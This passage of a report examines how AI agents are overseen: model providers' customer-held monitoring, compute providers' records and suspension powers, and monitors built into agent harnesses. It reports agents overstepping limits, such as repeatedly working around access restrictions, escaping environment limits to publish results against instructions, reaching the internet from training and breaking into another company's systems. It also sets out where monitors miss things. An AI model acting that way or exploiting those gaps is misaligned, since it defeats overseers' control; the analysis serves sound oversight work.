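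Two techniques discussed in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI employee Tetali, might make such a guarantee possible. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a machine that the machine's operator can't read, and remote attestation gives an outsider cryptographic proof of the software running there. If OpenAI used both and published the software, a customer could check that the monitor released only the promised signal, rather than having to take OpenAI's word for it.

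### Anthropic's revised system

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it had worked on with more than 100 customers. Help Net Security cautions that these customers were a self-selected group of large buyers. Anthropic still requires data to be kept for 30 days, but customers can now keep it in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable models with zero data retention.

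The revised system answers most of the objections. Anthropic no longer has to hold the data, its employees don't have to read it, and alerts go to the customer's own staff. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for these models, told Metz that Anthropic expected those fees to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already spend on cloud storage.

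An early version came out on 23 November 2026. Turow said that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company, occasionally performs 15-minute scans of the stored data. When a scan detects a possible threat, the system creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, and security teams can import it into the software they use for other alerts. It may concern deliberate misuse or an agent that has gone beyond what its user intended, for instance by breaking into an internal database. Anthropic also receives an alert but has no access to the underlying data.

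| | Anthropic's standard rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the prompts and outputs | Anthropic, or the cloud company that hosts the model | The customer, in its own cloud storage | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| For how long | At least 30 days | 30 days | Not announced |
| Who can read flagged content | A small group of Anthropic reviewers | The customer | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
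| State in late November 2026 | In force by default | Public beta | Tested with early customers; extent of rollout unclear |

The two companies' approaches are now much closer than they were in August. Both would let the customer hold the evidence while the provider's software searches it, so they share the weaknesses of that design.

If a key is stolen or an agent misbehaves, the customer has every reason to act on the alert. But if the customer is the wrongdoer, the alert goes to the suspect, who also controls the evidence. The provider can still suspend the account, but it has to base that decision on an alert it can't investigate. Honest customers risk suspension over a false alarm. The Indian Express observed in August that OpenAI had given few details of how it would handle false alarms, beyond allowing customers to appeal. Anthropic says human reviewers add value by confirming real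 misuse and clearing false alarms. Under both systems the reviewer works for the customer, so a customer that assigns no one to review flags loses much of the benefit.

Customer-held storage may also weaken the main advantage of monitoring at the model API, which is that a provider holding all the traffic can compare prompts from different customers. If each customer keeps its own prompts under its own keys, the provider may be able to compare only the alerts. Both companies want to find patterns across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement whether those accounts can belong to different customers. The loss is probably modest for now, because these arrangements are for eligible business customers and consumer accounts stay under ordinary retention.

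### What the model provider can't know

Even a provider that kept every prompt would not know everything the customer knows about its own business, such as whether the trip behind a hotel receipt was genuine. An agent that proposes to delete 10,000 customer records may be carrying out a legal duty or destroying evidence. A security test and a real intrusion can involve the same tool calls, and the difference is whether the system's owner agreed.

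The model provider lacks the same information about what tools do as a model gateway does. Once the harness has a response, the model provider can't stop the tool call that follows, though the tool's own provider or a tool gateway might be able to.

The 150,000 daily actions inside the example firm's purchased software reach the model provider through the vendors' accounts. Unless a vendor passes on some identifier, the model provider can't tell which of the vendor's customers an action belongs to, let alone which employee. The vendor can more easily tell. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, suggests that the end-user monitoring its members do may also be relevant to companies that build on their models. The firm can't assume that its vendors monitor end users, and may have to ask for this in the contract.

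Work split among providers is harder to piece together. Little is lost if a harness changes models partway through a task and sends the new provider the whole conversation. But when separate agents use different providers, each provider receives only the traffic of its own agents. Suppose 200 of the firm's 400 agents use one provider and 200 use another. If two agents picked at random collude, there's about a 50% chance that neither provider receives both sides of the exchange. With three agents, the chance that neither receives all the traffic rises to about 75%. A model gateway at the firm could cover all the agents, if they used it. Providers can also share what they find, as Anthropic did with industry partners after the GTG-1002 case, but that generally happens after an investigation and doesn't give either company a live view of the other's traffic.

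When somebody else runs an open-weight model, its developer receives no prompts, can't add a classifier and has no account to suspend. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* implicitly accepts this limit. It recommends that governments require inference providers, the services that host and run models, to secure the systems they control, along with developers, deployers and users. When the example firm's engineer runs an open-weight model on a laptop, there is no inference provider either. But a deployment too large for a laptop usually needs chips in somebody's data centre.

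## What can a compute provider see and do?

Anyone who rents chips to run an open-weight model depends on a compute provider, which bills for the machines and can turn them off. The largest compute providers are clouds such as AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and each is a chokepoint for many deployments.

An agent may depend on two compute providers. Suppose the example firm rents ordinary servers from one cloud to run the harnesses of the 320 agents behind its gateway, while the models run on chips in another company's data centre. The first cloud also carries the agents' network traffic. Neither provider normally reads the prompts.

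### Banks as a model for clouds

The fullest case for giving these companies a part in oversight comes from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They want compute providers to act as intermediaries between governments and AI companies, much as banks do under the rules against money laundering. A bank identifies its customers, keeps records of their transactions, looks into suspicious ones and can freeze an account. Heim and colleagues propose four similar roles for a compute provider:

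- As a securer, it protects the models and data on its machines from theft, with locks, firewalls and barriers between customers.
- As a record keeper, it stores information on who its customers are and how much computing they use, so that investigators can trace an incident later.
- As a verifier, it checks what customers tell it, for instance that a company is training several small models, as declared, and not a single large one.
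- As an enforcer, it restricts or withdraws computing from customers who break the law or its own terms of service.

Cloud providers already do much of the first two jobs for business reasons. Verification takes more effort because somebody has to analyse the records. Heim and colleagues treat enforcement as a separate job because a provider may need to act on evidence from elsewhere, such as police intelligence.

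The proposal covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and so applies to the few companies able to train them or deploy them at scale. It includes companies that own their data centres, so a large developer couldn't exempt itself by describing its computing as internal. Heim and colleagues present the proposal as a concept for debate, not a policy ready for adoption.

### What bills and hardware readings reveal

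Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers and read the privacy policies of others to find out what data they hold.

| Data | What it reveals | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP addresses | Who the customer is | Yes |
| Hardware requested and hours used | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Roughly what kind of work is running, and how much | Yes |
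| Activity of each chip and its memory | The same, more precisely | Some do |
| Code, data and model settings | What the work is for | No |

Customers can give false names and addresses, but it is very difficult for them to falsify the bill. From the bill, a provider can estimate the computing available to a customer:

computing = number of chips × top speed of each chip × time × share of that speed in use

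Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 34% of their top speed for 90 days, to reach that threshold. Few customers rent that many, so a provider can use bills alone to identify the customers relevant to a rule about frontier training.

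The provider's estimate of how much computing a customer used is an upper limit for any single job, because the customer can divide the same chips among one large training run, several small ones and a model that answers users' questions. Hardware readings help narrow down how the chips were used, but they don't show which data went into a model, whether the developer ran a particular safety test or what anyone asked an agent to do. To learn these things, the provider would have to inspect the customer's code and data, which its terms of service generally forbid unless the customer agrees, the law requires it or the cluster needs maintenance.

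### Recognising a training run

Most research on classifying workloads is about detecting whether a set of chips is training a model or doing something else. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 classifier that distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads. They doubt that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers had generated most of the data in this field by running the workloads themselves on only a few hardware configurations. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm could lead to a report to a regulator.

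Newer classifiers are more accurate and slow the chips less. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide as standard, including power, temperature and memory use. Taking these readings once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip or involve the customer's code or data. Across 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other runs.

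Even that false-positive rate can make most alarms false, because most work in a cloud isn't training. Suppose a cloud runs 10,000 jobs and 100 of them are training runs. At those rates the classifier would flag 99 of the 100, along with about 303 of the other 9,900 jobs, so three out of four alarms would be false. A provider can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the classifier would then miss more training runs.

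A regulator that doesn't trust the data centre's operator could measure the power supply from outside. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that detects the rhythm of training. About once a second, the chips compute together and then exchange their results, and power use rises and falls with each round. The method follows this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so testing each one separately would produce about three false alarms a day at a facility that wasn't training AI. Combining a day's readings lowers the false-alarm rate considerably.

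Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and they acknowledge that other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector. They cite a more direct method, a probe on the chips' power cables, which distinguished training from both inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. All these methods become less accurate when an operator disguises the work, and Rahman and Tajdari achieved 43 to 87% accuracy on the hardest such cases.

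### One agent among many

Running an agent is inference, the use of an already trained model, rather than training. Even a perfect version of either classifier would therefore put an agent that files hotel receipts, an agent that collects colleagues' home addresses and every chatbot in the same category.

A provider can make finer distinctions, but doing so slows the job down. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system, WAVE, that distinguishes families of inference work with 87 to 93% accuracy. Its measurements add 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. The provider would learn something about the kind of model being run, but still wouldn't know what task the agent was doing.

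Shared hardware makes it even harder for a compute provider to identify what one agent is doing. Kimpson and colleagues explain that servers running language models process many requests in one batch and add or remove requests at every step. A chip's power use reflects the whole batch, so the provider can't use readings from that chip to single out a request from an agent committing fraud.

Running an agent also takes far less computing than a reportable training run. Rahman and Tajdari ran DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, on servers with no more than eight chips. A customer who rents one eight-chip server to run a harmful agent uses 1/7,500 of the chips in Heim and colleagues' example of a reportable training run. If the agent uses a hosted model instead, its harness needs no AI chips. The cloud provider running the harness then hosts a small server that exchanges encrypted messages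 with a model API and a few websites, as does much modern business software.

Heim and colleagues suggest that rules for deployment could take account of a model's access to the outside world and its ability to act without close supervision, two of the main things that make an agent risky. A provider can't see either one from billing data or power readings, so it would have to ask the customer.

For very large deployments, it may be enough for the compute provider to ask customers about their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that a provider that identifies a large deployment of agents could require proof that the user has adopted measures such as identifiers or logs. The provider could find candidates from its billing data and check the customer's declaration against the hardware readings, as Heim and colleagues recommend for training. Because this check depends on scale, it would apply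 to a retailer with 10,000 harmless customer-service agents but miss a fraudster with one agent.

Record keeping works for agents much better than verification does. Suppose a bank traces an intrusion to the network address of a rented server. The bank can't tell who was behind it, but the cloud provider can look up which customer had that address at the time. If the server was calling a hosted model, its traffic records may also show which model provider to contact next. The cloud provider can do all this without having recognised the agent as an agent, let alone a harmful one.

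The cloud's security tools are also useful, mainly to honest deployers. The example firm could use its cloud's firewall to force traffic through its gateway.

### When the cloud hosts the model

A cloud provider can see far more when it runs the model as well as the chips. Large providers sell managed model services, such as Amazon Bedrock, in which customers send prompts to an API and the provider runs everything behind it. The provider's software receives the prompts in readable form, so it can scan them for misuse and refuse a single request without affecting the rest of the account. Heim and colleagues exclude these services from their definition of a compute provider, although they think the same four roles could help if governments wanted to regulate them.

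Suppose two engineers at the example firm use the same open-weight model from the same cloud. One rents a server and installs the model on it, and the other calls the model through the managed service. Even if the chips are identical, the cloud can screen the second engineer's prompts but, under its ordinary terms, not the first's. For the second engineer, the cloud is in effect the model provider and has a model provider's limits.

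How much a cloud does with this access depends on the contract. Chan and colleagues collected some terms from 2023 and early 2024:

- Microsoft's service for OpenAI models offered some customers an API that logged neither prompts nor outputs, and allowed them to turn off safety filters and moderation classifiers.
- Google had an option with no logging that in practice kept logs for 72 hours. It also promised not to train AI systems on customers' data.

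In contrast, AWS made data sharing a condition of using Anthropic's most capable models, but Anthropic set that condition and it applied only to those models. The Microsoft and Google terms are more than two years old, so this evidence is not a sound basis for ranking the three clouds. It does suggest that deployers should check, for each model they use, whether customers can switch off the monitoring, how long the cloud stores the text, and whether it passes the text to the developer.

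### Proving something about a hidden workload

A cloud provider can usually read the data on the servers it rents out, even if its policy is not to. Confidential computing prevents this in hardware by keeping the data in a protected area of the machine that the provider cannot access. Heim and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 and many ordinary processors have this feature, and that cloud providers were increasingly offering it by 2024. The provider still knows who is paying and for how many machines, but it cannot read the protected data even under a court order.

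Remote attestation can preserve some oversight by letting a customer prove a fact about its software to the cloud provider or a regulator without handing over any other code or data. Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer could use attestation to prove that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, or that it left a certain dataset out of training.

An agent's deployer might use the same method to prove that every tool call passes through an agreed monitor before it leaves the protected area. This would give the cloud provider some assurance about the agent without requiring it to read private data such as email. The proof would show that the monitor was running, but not that it was effective, and it would not cover a second agent that the deployer ran somewhere else. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such techniques in commercial use.

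A managed model service that blocked its own access to prompts in this way could then screen them only by putting the screening software inside the protected area too.

### Customer identification since Executive Order 14110

A cloud provider's records are much less useful if the name on the account is false. The US government first moved to make providers verify customers' identities in January 2021, when President Trump's Executive Order 13984 directed the Department of Commerce to write "know your customer" rules for US clouds with foreign customers (Hayes, Tremaine et al., 2021, *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*). Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

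The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) combined the two. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a US cloud would have to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and verify the customer's identity. It would have to do the same for anyone who owned at least a quarter of the customer, make its foreign resellers follow the same procedure, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. US customers were exempt. Heim and colleagues report that critics thought the rule would do little against cyber threats while harming privacy and the competitiveness of US clouds. Heim and colleagues would have preferred a narrower rule, limited to foreign and domestic customers using computing on the scale of frontier AI.

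President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. This removed one of the proposal's two legal bases, but the duty to identify customers was also based on the 2021 order. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, and its status since then is unclear.

The government has since made more progress through export controls. In May 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned suppliers that it is a red flag for possible military or weapons use when a data centre trains models for companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Baker McKenzie describes a separate BIS policy that requires recipients of AI chips exported to China and Macau to have rigorous customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

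A binding rule followed on 19 November 2026. It requires suppliers to have a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre that they know will give companies based in those countries or Macau access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly the power of 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

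The rule requires suppliers to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers fall into the restricted group, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the data centre won't provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Using a reseller doesn't remove the duty to investigate. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to find out about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information.

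The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that the export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it the power to make such a rule, apparently because it thought legislation was needed.

In late 2026 the US has a form of customer identification for data centres, meant to keep computing power from certain countries. It is based on where a customer is headquartered and how many chips the customer can use. A server with eight H100s is about 1% of the threshold. The rule gives a data centre operator no reason to notice if a company in an allied country, with no parent or customers in the restricted group, rents that server for an agent that defrauds pensioners.

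### The surveillance objection

Lowering the thresholds to cover ordinary agents would be dangerous, as Chan and colleagues explain. A few companies dominate the computing market, so monitoring all their users would come close to "monitoring much of society". As people delegate more of their correspondence, shopping and medical questions to agents, records of agent activity will reveal more of what those people do. Governments or companies could abuse these records, and an attacker could steal them from a provider with poor security.

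Heim co-wrote both papers, and their positions are easier to reconcile for training than for agents. *Governing Through the Cloud* addresses privacy largely by limiting its scheme to a few companies whose workloads cost at least tens of millions of dollars. Monitoring those companies reveals little about private individuals. But a single harmful agent would fall below that threshold, and a threshold low enough to include it would also subject hospitals, law firms, small businesses and hobbyists to monitoring.

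Chan and colleagues propose several safeguards. Most of them limit who can use the data after someone has collected it:

- Officials would receive only as much detail as their purpose requires. Totals might be enough for setting policy, while an investigation of one user might need identifiable records.
- Access to identifiable records could require a compelling reason, approval from an independent adjudicator, or both.
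- Users or their representatives could hold the data instead of the compute provider, perhaps through a data trust.
- Providers could publish more about what they collect and what governments request.

The US futures regulator already works somewhat like this. It collects identifiable information only on traders above a certain size, so that it can add up their positions across brokers. Chan and colleagues would also start with voluntary standards and prioritize business uses over personal ones, though they accept that voluntary standards might not reveal malicious use.

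These safeguards would make misuse of the data less likely, but they wouldn't make the market less concentrated. If the three or four largest cloud providers all required the same proof from anyone running an agent, a customer who couldn't supply it would have few other providers to choose from. Limiting what providers collect seems a better protection than controlling access afterwards. Account records and bills are enough to trace a server after an incident, and providers need to keep those anyway. A general duty to inspect what customers run would be far more intrusive, and the classification results above give little reason to think it would find harmful agents.

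### Cutting off a customer

The compute provider's strongest power is to turn the machine off. This works even on open-weight models and doesn't depend on the harness, the gateway or the deployer. Heim and colleagues rate account suspension as highly feasible, since cloud providers already control access to their hardware and routinely suspend accounts. But in 2024 they considered it impossible to stop one particular model wherever it runs unless the provider had direct access to customers' code or data.

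Suspending a cloud account is a drastic way to stop one agent. If the example firm runs the harnesses of its 320 gateway agents under one account, suspending it stops 800,000 actions a day, of which the harmful agent takes about 2,500, or 0.3%. The firm's website and payroll may also go down if they use the same account. A cloud provider that knows this will want strong evidence before it acts, and the agent keeps running while the provider gathers it.

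Heim and colleagues mention smaller measures a provider can take, such as reducing a customer's computing power, charging a fine, or shutting down only the workload that caused concern. Reducing computing power makes sense for a training run that needs months of computing, but an agent can send a damaging email with almost none. Shutting down a single server is usually more promising for agents. It also does less harm if the accusation is wrong, and the customer can appeal while everything else keeps working.

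A determined customer may start again with another cloud provider or on its own hardware. Sharing the names of suspended customers would make that harder, but one provider's mistake could then shut a legitimate business out of all of them.

The cloud provider also has to know which server to stop. When a bank reports an attack from a particular address, the provider may be able to find the server easily if each agent has its own machine. If the firm runs all 320 harnesses on a shared pool of servers, the address identifies only the pool. The provider can then stop all of the agents or none of them, and only the firm's own records can identify the one responsible.

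## What does monitoring inside each deployment add?

A monitor inside a deployment reads one agent's activity from the deployer's own records in the harness, which include the user's request, the agent's permissions and every tool result. It can stop that agent without interrupting the deployer's other agents.

### Building a monitor into the harness

The harness is ordinary software that runs a loop, so a developer can add a monitor by making the harness report to it at fixed points in the loop. Five kinds of event cover most of what the monitor needs:

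- the start of a task, with the user's request, the standing instructions and the agent's tools and permissions
- each response from the model, with whatever reasoning the model provider returns
- each tool call, before the harness carries it out
- each result, including errors and refusals
- each change to the agent's context, such as loading a memory file or summarising earlier work

Developers can easily overlook changes to an agent's context. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the harness replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, and the prompt no longer contains the full trace. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI checks its internal coding agents whenever they summarise earlier work. A monitor that keeps its own copy of the trace still has the user's exact words, which the agent may no longer be following. OpenAI's *Safety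 and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, until the company trained them to do better.

The monitor also needs information about what the agent is allowed to do. Some limits are simple rules, such as a cap on the value of a claim. Others need a written description. For example, the description might say that the expense agent files claims for the employee who asks and has no reason to open anyone else's. A monitor that is an AI model can read this description alongside the trace.

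The deployer can also connect the monitor to records that the agent never uses. A monitor with access to the firm's travel bookings could catch the claim for an invented trip that a gateway would let through, and hold it until somebody explained it.

To pause an agent, the harness stops executing its tool calls and stops sending prompts to the model. The trace stays intact, so the agent can resume from the same point if the alert was a false alarm. But any programs or other agents that the agent has already started will keep running unless the harness stops them too.

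The monitor should run as a separate program under an account that the agent can't use, and store its copy of the trace where the agent can't edit it. This is especially important for coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) notes that such agents at OpenAI can inspect the code and documentation behind the company's safeguards and might try to alter them.

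### The same action in context

Suppose a finance clerk asks an agent to prepare the accounts for March. Along the way, the agent deletes 2,000 files and changes one bank account number in the firm's list of suppliers.

The trace shows that the agent created the deleted files an hour earlier as working copies and saved the finished accounts before deleting them. A simple rule against mass deletion would still block this step, which looks alarming on its own. The trace also shows that the new number in the supplier list came from an email the agent opened while looking for an invoice. The clerk didn't ask for that change, and the firm's next payment to the supplier would probably go to a fraudster. Seen alone, the change looks like routine data entry, and the agent has permission to make it.

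Real errors can also look like ordinary work, even when no outsider is involved. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes cases where an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a code repository, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, or tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes all of these to overeager models taking initiative their users didn't intend. Engineers delete branches and restructure databases as part of their jobs, so a list of forbidden commands would either block this work or miss the errors.

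### Checking each call

Anthropic sells a blocking check of this kind as part of Claude Code. By default, the harness used to ask users to approve every file change and command, so they couldn't leave a long task running unattended. Some developers turned the approvals off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a middle option, in which a classifier checks each tool call for potentially destructive actions, such as mass deletion, before the call runs.

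The case for checking actions before execution has become stronger as agents do more than look things up. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools that agents use.

A check on each call can miss harm that builds up over a session, as a model provider's classifiers can. The most detailed public account of monitoring whole sessions inside a deployment comes from OpenAI, which monitors the coding agents its own staff use.

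### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor reads the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. It reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end and assigns anything suspicious a category and severity level. Human reviewers receive only the suspicious cases, so most employees' work with the agents stays private from them.

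Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of traces. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every incident that employees reported through other channels, and some that probably nobody would have noticed otherwise.

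Most of the trouble came from agents that tried too hard to finish a task. In one case, an agent tried several times to get around an access restriction before it settled on a permitted method. OpenAI found that its own standing instructions had encouraged this, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. A deployer is well placed to make this kind of fix because it writes the instructions. A model provider that noticed the same behaviour in a customer's agent would have to ask the customer to change the prompt.

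### What the alert counts can show

These figures are good evidence that the monitor finds real problems without overwhelming its reviewers, since 1,000 alerts in five months is about seven a day. They show little about how much the monitor misses, which OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet measure confidently on real traffic.

The comparison with employees' reports helps, but how much it helps depends on the number of reports. If a monitor misses a share *m* of incidents, and each miss is independent of the others, its chance of catching all of *n* reported incidents is:

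(1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A monitor can get a perfect score on a handful of reports and still miss many incidents. With ten reports, a monitor that misses 26% of incidents would have a 5% chance of a perfect score. With 100 reports, the miss rate that gives the same chance falls to 3%.

Employees can also report only what they notice, and they are more likely to notice that an agent has deleted a folder than that it has read a file it had no reason to open. The monitor may therefore do worse on unreported incidents than on reported ones. It raised no alerts at the highest level, which could mean that no agent was scheming or that the monitor can't recognise scheming. In a separate OpenAI test, an agent tried to sabotage changes to code and the monitor scored perfectly, but OpenAI said that the test was easier than real work in several respects.

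The monitor also did not cover some coding agents, mostly custom or local setups, which produced less than 0.1% of the traffic. For scale, 0.1% of 20 million traces would be 20,000, or 20 times the number of moderate alerts. Custom setups may also be riskier than standard ones because fewer people have examined them.

In the summer, two outside reviewers, Rein and Kaufman (2026), spent three weeks examining the monitoring OpenAI had in place up to 21 July. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reports that they found several weaknesses the company had not known about. By October, OpenAI was also auditing samples of its internal traffic and testing the monitor on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. These are better ways to estimate what a monitor misses than counting its alerts.

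OpenAI's position is also unusually favourable. It builds the model, runs the harness and employs specialists to investigate alerts, and its monitor receives the model's full reasoning. From some model providers, the example firm would get at most a summary of that reasoning. The reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expects the problem to grow as models become more intelligent.

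Comparisons between models are harder when a monitor can read one model's reasoning more easily than another's. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra is better aligned, and its other tests support that view. But the monitor would also raise fewer flags if it had more trouble reading Astra's reasoning.

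### Restoring a long-running model

Reviewing a session only after it ends is of little use if the session lasts for days. OpenAI encountered this problem in 2026 with an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. After giving some staff access to the model, OpenAI observed behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had not captured.

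In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark, and the company had instructed it to share the results only on its internal Slack. The benchmark's rules called for submitting results on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's rules and got past the restrictions on its environment to do so, where earlier models had given up. A monitor that had only the benchmark's rules would have found nothing wrong with the submission. To recognize the problem, it would also have needed to know the company's instruction and which of the two took priority.

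OpenAI paused access to the model and rebuilt its safeguards. The new monitor checks the trace as it grows for signs that the agent is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. If it finds one, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether the agent may continue.

When an agent has exceeded its instructions, it makes sense to alert the user, who knows best what those instructions meant. But this doesn't help if the user is the one misusing the agent. A clerk who has an agent collect colleagues' home addresses would tell it to carry on. A deployer that wants to catch misuse by its own staff has to send some alerts to someone else.

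OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in recreations of a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards and was adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often.

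This is encouraging, but the test was fairly gentle. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it recreated or how many incidents the monitor missed. It had also used incidents from the same period to design the safeguards, so the test reveals little about failures nobody has seen yet. The model can also behave differently each time, so in some runs it may not have repeated the original misbehaviour.

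The severity ratings also deserve some caution. In one missed case, the agent issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. The low rating may therefore be partly due to luck, because the monitor would have missed the command even if it had worked.

### From coding agents to training runs

After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI revealed that its monitoring had been narrower than the March figures might suggest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated on internal deployments and on the training of its most advanced models, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The figure of more than 99.9% was a share of internal coding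 traffic and excluded the company's other agent activity.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the requirement also covers any internal use with tools. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a sensible default because the agent doesn't keep running when an investigation is inconclusive.

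OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting the activity, so the agent could still work for an hour before anyone paused it. An average agent at the example firm takes about 100 actions in that time. OpenAI can be faster than its target. In a September incident, the monitor flagged within 15 minutes that a model had reached the internet from a training run, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

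OpenAI has also begun to monitor customers' use of Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools. A customer may still need its own monitor. In the case of the altered supplier list, OpenAI's monitor could well detect that the new bank details came from an email, but it wouldn't have the firm's contract with the supplier to check them against.

### Many deployers, many monitors

Few companies could copy what OpenAI has built. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that most enterprises haven't made the engineering investment that monitoring requires, and that they currently choose what to monitor based on budget rather than risk. They recommend starting with the deployments where mistakes would do the most harm, such as an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications, and monitoring an agent that summarises meeting notes much more lightly.

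Besides installing the monitors, the example firm has to describe what the agents in each deployment are for and what they may do. If its 400 agents make up 50 deployments, it needs 50 descriptions, and somebody has to revise the description whenever a team adds a tool or gives an agent a new job. Otherwise, the monitor will raise false alarms about the new work or, worse, accept actions that the firm no longer permits. For purchased software, the vendor would have to install the monitor.

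The quality of monitoring will vary even between firms that use the same agent. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its individual and team plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Auto mode stayed optional for enterprise customers, and for those who reach the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud company, so that administrators could review the change. Anthropic planned to make it the default for them the following month, but until then they had auto mode's check only if someone at the firm had switched it on.

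When monitors vary in quality, their average detection rate understates the risk. If half of the firm's 50 monitors detect 80% of harmful actions and the other half detect 20%, the average is 50%. But an outsider who plants the same malicious instruction where all the agents will read it needs to get past only one of the weaker monitors.

Srikumar and Nguyen say that restricting what agents can do matters, but that restrictions work only against failures somebody has predicted. Preventing the accounts agent from editing the supplier list might seem simpler than maintaining 50 monitors, and it would have stopped the fraud without anyone having to detect it. But the firm would have had to realise in advance that an agent preparing accounts might change a supplier's bank details.

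Better engineering won't solve the harder problem of a deployer that intends harm, because whoever controls the harness can leave the monitor out, ignore its alerts or delete the trace. The firm's monitor can catch the clerk because only the firm controls the harness. If the firm itself ran a fraud, its monitor wouldn't protect anyone. In a less extreme case, a company's sales agent might mislead customers in ways that happen to be profitable. The company decides what its monitor should flag, and it may never include that behavior.

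Finally, separate monitors don't share their findings. Suppose the fraudulent email about the supplier's bank account reaches agents at 200 firms. Each firm's monitor might flag one strange edit, and each firm might correct its list without warning the others. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format for traces that records which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with privacy protections built in from the start. This would make findings easier to compare, but firms would still have to agree to share them, and many will hesitate because traces can contain customers' data and commercial secrets.

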